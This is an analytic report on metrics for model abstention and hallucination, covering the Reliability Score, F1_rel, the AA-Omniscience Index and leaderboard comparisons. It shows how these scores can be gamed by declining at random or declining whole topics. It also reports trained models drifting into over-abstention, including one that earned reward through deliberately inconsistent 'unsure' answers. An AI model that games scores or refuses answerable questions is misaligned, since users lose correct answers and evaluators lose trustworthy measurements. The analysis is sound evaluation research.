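But a low hallucination rate is easy to misread. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked why it was beating the leading models and suggested that it was almost an ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. Someone replying on behalf of OpenBMB, the Chinese laboratory that made the model, explained that many of the questions are too hard for a model of this size, so frequent refusals can produce a good rate without much knowledge. They advised reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered, and said that this was why the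 laboratory had not advertised the result.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gives more complete figures for MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the series. It attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and had a hallucination rate of 22%, which implies about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions and gives an index of −12. The larger Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right but scored −53, which implies about 69 wrong answers per hundred. Qwen would score higher than MiniCPM5-2B only if the penalty for each wrong answer were below about 0.16 points. Yet MiniCPM5-2B would have scored 0, a gain of 12 points, by declining every question, including the 8 per hundred it got right.

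### The Reliability Score

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, tried to design a score that discourages both reckless answering and excessive caution. They define truthfulness as the share of responses that are not wrong. If r is the share of questions declined, truthfulness is accuracy plus r. They then combine the two:

reliability(α) = α · truthfulness + (1 − α) · accuracy = accuracy + α · r.

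Here α represents how much the user minds errors. With a fixed α, this is the familiar threshold score that gives 1 for a right answer, α for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. For their overall score, however, Xu and colleagues set α equal to the answer rate, 1 − r. They wanted to push models that answer nearly everything towards caution and models that decline a lot towards answering. The formula becomes

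Reliability Score = accuracy + r(1 − r).

Model C gets zero, so the score passes the always-declining test. But the added term depends only on how many questions a model declines, not on which ones. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model declines half the questions.

A model can therefore raise its score by declining at random. If its forced-answer accuracy is a and it declines a random share r, it scores (1 − r)(a + r). The best choice is r = (1 − a)/2, which raises the score by (1 − a)²/4. Model A, with 60% accuracy, would go from 0.60 to 0.64 by declining 20 of 100 questions at random, although it would lose 12 right answers. A model with 20% accuracy would go from 0.20 to 0.36.

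The effect appears in Xu and colleagues' own results for a small Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last row of the table gives calculated values for the same model declining at random, based on its 25% selective accuracy without a system prompt.

| Version | Declined | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Reliability Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 1.6% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 26.2 |
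| Cautious system prompt | 53.9% | 10.4% | 22.6% | 35.2 |
| Trained with the paper's method | 42.6% | 17.0% | 29.6% | 41.5 |
| Declines at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 39.1 |

The cautious prompt raised the Reliability Score by 9 points, even though it cut accuracy by more than half and slightly lowered selective accuracy. Declining questions at random would have scored higher than every method in the comparison except the paper's own. That method improved the model's choice of which questions to answer on this test, but most of its 15-point gain came from how often the model abstained. Its result on simple arithmetic is more convincing, because selective accuracy rose from 37.8% to 72.8%.

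An and Xu point out a different fault, which appears when a model declines more than half the questions. Above one half, r(1 − r) falls as r rises, so replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score. In their example, where every question is unanswerable, a model that declines all of them scores 0, while one that declines half and invents answers to the rest scores 0.25.

Both faults come from a threshold that changes with the model's behaviour. Declining one more question raises the Reliability Score when the model's chance of answering it correctly is below 1 − 2r, where r is the share of questions already declined. A model that has declined nothing therefore gains by withholding any answer that isn't certain. After it has declined a quarter of the questions, the threshold is 50%. Once it has declined more than half, the threshold is negative, so even an answer that is sure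 to be wrong scores better than declining.

Readers also need to check which formula a paper used, because the same score name can refer to different formulas. Nguyen and colleagues report a "Reliability Score" of 0.999 for GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, where it got 93.2% of the questions right and declined 0.1%. Xu and colleagues' formula would give 0.933. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' reported values instead match (1 − r)² + r · accuracy, where r is the share of questions declined. This formula gives a perfect score to any model that never declines, however many questions it gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the cut-off for their abstention method to maximise their version of the score.

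### F1_rel, the proposed replacement

An and Xu's alternative uses their labels from before training, known for questions the model got right and unknown for the rest. After training, let a, b and c be the numbers of known questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines. Let d and e be the numbers of unknown questions that it answers wrongly and declines. Then

F1_ans = 2a / (2a + 2b + c + d),

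F1_abs = 2e / (c + d + 2e),

and F1_rel is the harmonic mean of the two. Model C gets zero because it has no right answers, and a model that never declines gets zero because it has no abstentions. When F1_rel is above zero, replacing an abstention on an unknown question with a wrong answer always lowers it, so it corrects the fault that An and Xu found.

F1_rel does not work on the example the paper uses to show that fault, because the example has no known questions. The paper reports a perfect 1 for the model that declines every unanswerable question and 0.67 for the one that guesses half the time, but those are values of F1_abs. The formula for F1_rel gives zero divided by zero for the perfect model and zero for the other.

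Random declining can also produce a relatively good F1_rel. In An and Xu's comparison, the original Llama 3 8B answered 37.1% of a set of real Google queries correctly. Randomly withholding half of its answers would give an F1_rel of about 48%. Four of the seven methods they compared scored lower, between 26% and 45%. The best, their own, scored 61%.

The metric has a narrower use than the Reliability Score. An and Xu acknowledge that it works only for evaluating training or prompting methods, because the tester has to know what the model could answer beforehand. It therefore can't rank finished models from different companies.

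### Declining a whole topic

A pooled score can also make a model look more discerning than it is when the model declines selectively. Suppose a test has 100 questions on an easy topic and 100 on a hard one. The model gets 90 of the easy questions right and would get 30 of the hard ones right, but it declines all the hard ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 questions on a hard topic with 30% accuracy. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and declining scores 0, then declining the whole hard topic doubles the total score from 40 to 80. It also raises selective accuracy from 60% to 90%, but withholds 30 right answers from the user. If the model has the same high confidence on every easy question and the same low confidence on every hard one, its AUROC across all 200 questions is 0.81, because most of its right answers are on easy questions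 and most of its wrong ones are on hard questions. Within each group, AUROC is 0.50, because confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Declining every question on the hard topic looks like gaming to someone who asks about it, because they get no help and the published selective accuracy of 90% excludes their questions. A developer could raise the score just as much by filtering out a list of subjects, without making the model any better at judging its answers.

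Declining all the hard questions can be justified if the model can't tell which ones it would get right, so that its best estimate for each is a 30% chance. Answering at that level loses points on average whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With a penalty of 1, Chow's rule is to decline them all, and the model can't avoid losing the 30 answers it would have got right.

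Which reading is right depends on whether the model has information it isn't using. Suppose its confidence separates the 100 hard questions into a group of 30, of which it would get 24 right, and a group of 70, of which it would get 6 right. It could then answer the 30 and decline the rest.

| Policy | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 60% | 100% | 40 |
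| Declines the hard topic | 45% | 90% | 9% | 80 |
| Declines only the 70 worst hard questions | 57% | 88% | 19% | 98 |

With a penalty of 1, a model that can make the finer distinction scores highest by using it, so the score doesn't reward declining the whole topic. Selective accuracy and the hallucination rate do reward it, because both get worse when the model adds 30 answers, 80% of them correct. It seems fair to call blanket declining "gaming" when a metric ranks it above a better policy that the model could have followed, but not when the model has no better policy available.

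### Models that drifted towards declining

Training can unintentionally make a model decline too often. In one of An and Xu's experiments, the reward depended only on whether the model's "sure" or "unsure" label matched how often its sampled answers agreed. Qwen 2.5 7B learned to decline almost every question, because it could earn the reward by producing wrong answers that disagreed with each other and marking them all "unsure". Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the problem.

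An and Xu also tested SE-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions on which its sampled answers vary widely. After they used it to train Llama 3 8B on Pararel questions, the model's accuracy on Pararel fell only from 48.8% to 45.9%, but its accuracy on science exam questions, which it had not trained on, fell from 65.3% to 9.2%. They found that the method tended to over-abstain outside its training set.

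F1_abs shows little sign of this collapse. SE-Tuning scored 50.4% on the science questions, and declining every question would have scored 51.5%. Of the seven methods tested with that model, only An and Xu's own, at 53.3%, scored higher than declining every question.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on arithmetic, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. When they tested it on GSM8K, it declined 51% of the problems and its selective accuracy fell from 25.0% to 17.6%. The training may also have damaged its ability to solve word problems. Its score with a penalty of 1 rose from −49 to −32, even though the answers it still gave had become less reliable. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained on stated thresholds drifted the same way.

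These experiments all used small models. They show that ordinary training can produce blanket declining, particularly on questions unlike the training data, but not that companies use it to rank higher on leaderboards. The attempt rates from Jackson and colleagues suggest that blanket declining was uncommon among the leading models of late 2025.

### What the remedies stop

**An accuracy floor** would exclude any model that answers too few questions correctly from a ranking by hallucination rate or selective accuracy. It would exclude Model C and remove MiniCPM5-1B from the top of the list. It wouldn't prevent topic-level declining, because the model in the example still has 45% accuracy and would pass a floor of 40%. It would also exclude a weak model that declines for good reason. The tester could instead require each model to keep a fixed share of its forced-answer accuracy. The model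 in the example keeps 90 of its 120 right answers, or 75%, so an 80% requirement would exclude it even if it had made the best decision available.

**Coverage by topic** shows which topic is missing. In the example, pooled coverage is 50%, but coverage is 100% on the easy topic and 0% on the hard one. A score for each topic isn't enough. Jackson and colleagues' results page breaks the index down by subject and, for software engineering, by programming language, but a model that declined every law question would still score 0 in law and rank above every model that gave more wrong answers than right ones there. Coverage by topic doesn't address a model that declines at random within each subject, and a broad heading such as "law" can hide a smaller area where the model always declines questions.

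**A cost for declining** would take away Model C's free zero, since the Omniscience Index has no penalty for refusing. If each abstention loses d points, answering pays when

p > (L − d) / (1 + L).

Penalizing each abstention by d has the same effect on rankings as lowering the error penalty L. Adding d to every outcome and dividing by 1 + d gives an ordinary penalty score with an error penalty of (L − d)/(1 + d). With L = 1, the model scores higher by answering the hard topic than by declining it only when d exceeds 0.4, which is equivalent to an error penalty below 3/7. It would then gain by giving 100 answers of which 70 are wrong. Penalizing abstentions makes sense if they really do burden the user, for example with a wait for a specialist, but the penalty is the same for a needless abstention as for a good one.

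**Within-topic AUROC** compares right and wrong answers only when they come from the same topic. This removes the credit for recognising that a subject is hard, which helps to decide between the two readings of the example. AUROC within the hard topic is 0.50 if the model can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be right, and 0.86 if it can separate the 30 better questions from the other 70. In the second case, the model wasted information by declining the whole topic. The measure needs an answer and a confidence score for every question, but it doesn't take into account which questions the model declines, so a model could score 1 within every topic and still decline everything. It shouldn't replace the pooled figure, because it is useful for a model to know which subjects it is bad at.

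A forced-answer run is the most informative remedy because it shows how the model would have answered the questions it declined. Wu and colleagues define two conditions that a tester can check with it. For a threshold t, accuracy should be above t on the questions the model chose to answer and below t on the questions it declined. If Model A declined questions at random, it would fail the second condition at a threshold of 50%, because it would get 60% of the declined questions right when forced to answer. The model that declines the hard topic passes both conditions, with 90% accuracy on the questions it answered and 30% on those it declined.

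That pass is correct if the model cannot tell the hard questions apart. But the model would also pass if it could have picked out the 30 questions it answers with 80% success, because its average over the topic is still 30%. To find that group, the tester has to split the declined questions by confidence. The forced run also depends on the model answering as carefully as it normally does. If it guesses carelessly on questions it would normally decline, its abstentions will look more justified than they were.

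## What leading models' results show

Some leading models get more questions right than their rivals and also give fewer wrong answers, so the most accurate models aren't necessarily the ones that guess most. This differs from the tradeoff within a single model, which loses some right answers along with the wrong ones when it declines more questions. The published figures are less useful for explaining why some models do better on both counts, because they rarely include a run in which the model must answer every question.

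### How AA-Omniscience tests a model

Most of the evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark behind the Omniscience Index. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Jackson and colleagues wrote them with an automated agent that used GPT-5. The agent took facts from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped ambiguous questions. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

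The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. Models therefore probably get a much larger share of these questions wrong than of the questions people usually ask.

Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not that a wrong answer loses one point. A model that interprets the instruction as requiring near certainty will decline many questions that it has a 60% or 70% chance of getting right, even though it would score higher by answering them.

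In the first results, larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This suggests that a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess rather than abstain are separate qualities.

### The leaders since November 2025

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models in those first results, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with only 36% accuracy because it gave fewer wrong answers, about 31 per hundred questions, compared with 39 for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5.

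The table shows how the lead changed. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the index and the accuracy. The accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon and the limit for GPT-6 Astra are also calculated.

| Date | Version of the test | Leader | Index | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31 |
| Soon afterwards | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 40 |
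| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22 |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | At most about 65% | At most about 21 |
| Late 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead through its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous best, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It also gave more wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, so in this case the more accurate model guessed more.

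In the March 2026 results of Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39 fewer of the 6,000 questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but also gave 1,067 fewer wrong answers. Its index was more than twice as high despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Figures for the same model also changed within version 1. Gemini 3 Pro's index was 13 at release and 16 in March, and Grok 4's accuracy rose from 39% to 41%. A new grader may be the reason. The original paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Artificial Analysis was using Gemini 3 Flash by the time it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company reported that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, but that index averages several benchmarks, so the change on AA-Omniscience alone could be larger.

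Version 1.1, from October 2026, changed the test much more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the test to 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1.

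Removing easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and index without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its index is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the tester removes 20 questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its index falls to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because that rate excludes right answers.

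The company says that most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. No fixed correction can therefore convert scores between the two versions. The table's ten-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is not a measured difference between them.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April 2026, at 57%, but its index was only 20. The 37-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 86%, because it gave wrong answers to 37 of the 43 questions per hundred that it did not get right.

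The same arithmetic links the three published figures for any model:

index = 100 · (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)).

Multiplying the hallucination rate by 1 − accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrong, which the index subtracts from accuracy. The formula is exact even when some answers are partly correct, because 1 − accuracy includes them.

About 61% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so its 86% hallucination rate is not the share of its answers that were false. It answered about 94 of every 100 questions and got 57 right. The 61% would be a little lower if some of the other six responses were partly correct answers instead of abstentions.

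A model with a far lower hallucination rate can be less reliable when it answers. In the March results, Claude 4.5 Haiku with reasoning had a hallucination rate of 26%, which was low because it often declined to answer. It got 17% of the questions right and 22% wrong, so only about 45% of its answers were right. An answer from Haiku is therefore less likely to be right than one from GPT-5.5.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more answers. If GPT-5.5 learned the answers to the six questions per hundred that it had declined or only partly answered, it would get 63 right and 37 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 86% to 100%, even though it would give the same number of wrong answers.

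Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know. This description treats every question the model didn't answer correctly as one it should have declined. It also counts every abstention in the model's favour, even when the model withheld a correct answer.

The formula is useful for checking published figures. In March 2026, the results page listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. With an accuracy of 36%, a rate of 0% would give an index of 36, but the paper reports an index of 4.8, which implies a rate of about 49%, so the zero is probably a missing value.

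### Nearly the same index, different kinds of model

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, each at its highest-scoring setting, according to Jackson and colleagues. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of all, 67%. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, and the third had 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most about 65%.

The index and the accuracy are enough to recalculate the score for any error penalty L:

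score = L × index − (L − 1) × accuracy.

This equals accuracy at L = 0 and the index at L = 1. Above 1, accuracy enters with a minus sign because, if two models have the same index, the more accurate one has as many extra wrong answers as extra correct ones. Any penalty above 1 therefore gives it the lower score.

The table applies the formula to Astra and Fable 5.1, and to a pair from March 2026 for which the results give unrounded figures.

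| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 67 | 43 | −5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 65% | At most 21% | At most 65 | 44 | At least 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.0% | 42.4% | 54.0 | 11.6 | −73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.7% | 40.0 | 12.4 | −43.0 |

Fable 5.1 leads at L = 0 and Astra leads at L = 1 and L = 3. The one-point lead at L = 1 means little because the margin of error on each index is about two points either way, if the 6,000 questions are treated as a random sample. Astra at a higher reasoning effort scored 43, the same as Fable 5.1, so changing Astra's reasoning effort made as much difference as switching to another company's model.

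The models differ more at L = 3, where each error loses three points and a model must get more than 75% of its answers right to score above zero. About 74% of Fable 5.1's answers were right, compared with at least about 76% of Astra's. A user facing that penalty would have done better with Astra, although Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly.

Models with similar indices can answer very differently. The March pair, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have indices less than a point apart, but Gemini gave 14 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Their scores are equal when each wrong answer subtracts 0.95 of the credit for a right one. Gemini is the better choice for users who can easily check answers, and Claude is better for those who can't.

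Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the index could deduct only half a point for each error, because a full-point penalty makes declining every question look too good. With the smaller penalty, Gemini 3 Flash would lead Sonnet 4.6 by about 33 points to 26. Claude 4.1 Opus would still have led Grok 4 in November 2025, but only by about a point.

### The Gemini 4 models

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Google models have the lowest hallucination rates: Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon also leads the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

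Carbon's two figures imply an accuracy of about 58.6%, give or take a point for rounding. It gave wrong answers to about 4.6% of the questions and left more than a third without a full answer. When it did answer, it was right about 93% of the time, or somewhat less if it gave many partly correct answers.

Argon's accuracy is at most about 49%, because anything higher, combined with its 4% hallucination rate, would have put it among the top three on the index. An accuracy between 45% and 49% would fit both its hallucination rate and its ranking. The low rate alone doesn't establish that accuracy, since MiniCPM5-1B had an even lower rate on version 1 and answered almost nothing. At 45% accuracy, Argon would score about 43 on the index and give only two wrong answers per hundred questions.

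Argon's lower rate wouldn't make it the better choice for most users. Per hundred questions, Carbon gets at least nine more right than Argon and at most about three more wrong. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer would have to lose at least three before Argon scored higher.

These results rule out a fixed tradeoff between accuracy and caution. In November 2025, the most accurate models got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 39% or more. Carbon gets 59% right and 5% wrong. The question sets differ, but the company made version 1.1 harder for most models, so easier questions are unlikely to explain an improvement of that size.

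There is still a tradeoff between the leading models. Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the version 1.1 questions right and about 22% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 11% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 and Carbon tie at a penalty of about 0.54 per wrong answer. Leaving partly correct answers aside, Fable 5.1 answers about 27 more questions per hundred than Carbon, and the extra answers are in effect right 35% of the time. If Fable 5.1 could identify those answers and decline them, it would match Carbon exactly. The figures are therefore consistent with the two models being equally good at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, with Fable 5.1 answering at a much lower confidence threshold.

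Carbon's tendency to abstain may also depend on the prompt. The prompt for every model on this test says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and a model that follows such instructions closely could guess much more in an ordinary conversation without them.

The company's overall Intelligence Index rewards the same profile differently. Version 5.0.1 weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. Carbon gets about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4.

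That formula can slightly penalize a model like Fable 5.1 for a correct answer. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, the model correctly answered one that it had previously declined. Its higher accuracy would add 0.1 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract 0.11. On these rounded figures, the combined contribution of the two measures would fall from 8.36 to 8.35, while the Omniscience Index would rise by one point.

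### One model at different settings

If a tester keeps a model's answers fixed and raises the confidence required to answer, the numbers of right and wrong answers can only fall or stay the same. A change that produces more right answers and fewer wrong ones must have another cause. The March 2026 results, which include several models at more than one setting, show both patterns.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
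|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29.3% | 43.0% | 27.7% | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 40.7% | 44.7% | 14.6% | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 45.7% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 32.9 |

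With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 gave five more right answers per hundred questions and twelve fewer wrong ones. It answered less often but got more right, which changing the confidence cut-off for answering could not achieve alone. Reasoning probably helped it recall some facts and notice that it was unsure of others, but these totals don't show how much each effect contributed.

GPT-5.2 improved in the same way when it went from no reasoning to medium effort. From medium to the highest effort, however, it gave 6.1 more right answers per hundred but also 7.1 more wrong ones, so its index fell by a point. The extra effort helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.86 times the credit for a right one. The change is consistent with a move along a single risk-coverage curve, with the model giving answers it had previously withheld. It is equally consistent with a mixture,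 in which longer reasoning corrected some answers and led the model to give others it had withheld.

The two Gemini models are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 18 more questions per hundred without a full answer than Gemini 3 Pro did, but its number of right answers fell by less than one per hundred. If Google had only made the older model more cautious, that model would have had to pick out 1,106 questions of which it got only 39 (3.5%) right. That isn't impossible, since GPT-5-mini got only about one in eleven of its extra answers right when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. But it would mean that Gemini 3 Pro had good information about its own errors and hardly used it.

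Models from different companies also differ in their training data and in how they interpret the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude Opus 4.6, which got 46% right and 33% wrong at its best setting. Gemini therefore scored higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. It also guessed less, so greater accuracy doesn't require more guessing.

### Results from other tests

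Among the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, the most accurate declined almost no questions, while the least accurate declined about a third. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on AA-Omniscience a month later did not fit the pattern.

In a clearer counterexample from the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA, but their hallucination rates by Artificial Analysis' formula were 33% and 99%. OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26% and 75%. Its 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore not comparable with Artificial Analysis' 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

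Models with different rates of accuracy and abstention can get similar net scores in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, as they can on the Omniscience Index. Each developer also chooses the prompt and settings for testing its own models, so different results in two companies' cards may be due to differences in their tests.

All of these tests use single questions with short answers. HalluHard instead starts conversations from 950 opening questions and continues them for three turns, with and without web search. In a conversation, a false claim in the first turn can carry over into the next two. Web search also changes what the test measures, because a model can look up a fact it doesn't know instead of declining. Hallucination rates from HalluHard and AA-Omniscience therefore aren't comparable, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

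### Knowledge, self-knowledge or willingness

The counts on a leaderboard give only a rough range for how much a model knows. If forcing a model to answer every question leaves its existing answers unchanged, its forced-answer accuracy lies between its ordinary accuracy and 100% minus its share of wrong answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Lowest possible forced-answer accuracy | Highest possible |
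|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 95% |

The more questions a model declines, the wider the range of how much it could know. Fable 5.1 leads Carbon by nine points on accuracy, but Carbon could know less than Fable 5.1 or considerably more. The top of Carbon's range is unlikely, because Carbon would have to know the answer to every question it declined, and it declined more than a third of the questions.

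A tester could narrow this down by rerunning each model on the same questions, this time requiring an answer to every one, and recording a confidence score for each answer.

If one model has higher forced-answer accuracy, it can produce more of the correct answers. If the two models have equal forced-answer accuracy, the tester can compare their risk-coverage curves. The model with lower selective risk at the same coverage is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If the curves also match and only coverage in the ordinary run differs, the model with higher coverage has a lower threshold for answering.

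The tester would compare the two Gemini models at 78% coverage, the share of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered if none of its answers were partly correct. About 71% of those answers were right. The tester would remove Gemini 3 Pro's least confident forced answers until its coverage was also 78%. If about 71% of the remaining answers were right, greater caution could explain the whole improvement. Removing answers at random would leave 56% to 60% of the rest right, so a result near that level would show that Gemini 3 Pro's confidence scores could not have produced the newer model's results.

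Gemini 3.1 Pro would also need a forced run. A forced-answer accuracy above 60% would be higher than Gemini 3 Pro could possibly score, and would show that the newer model also has more knowledge, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly in the ordinary run.
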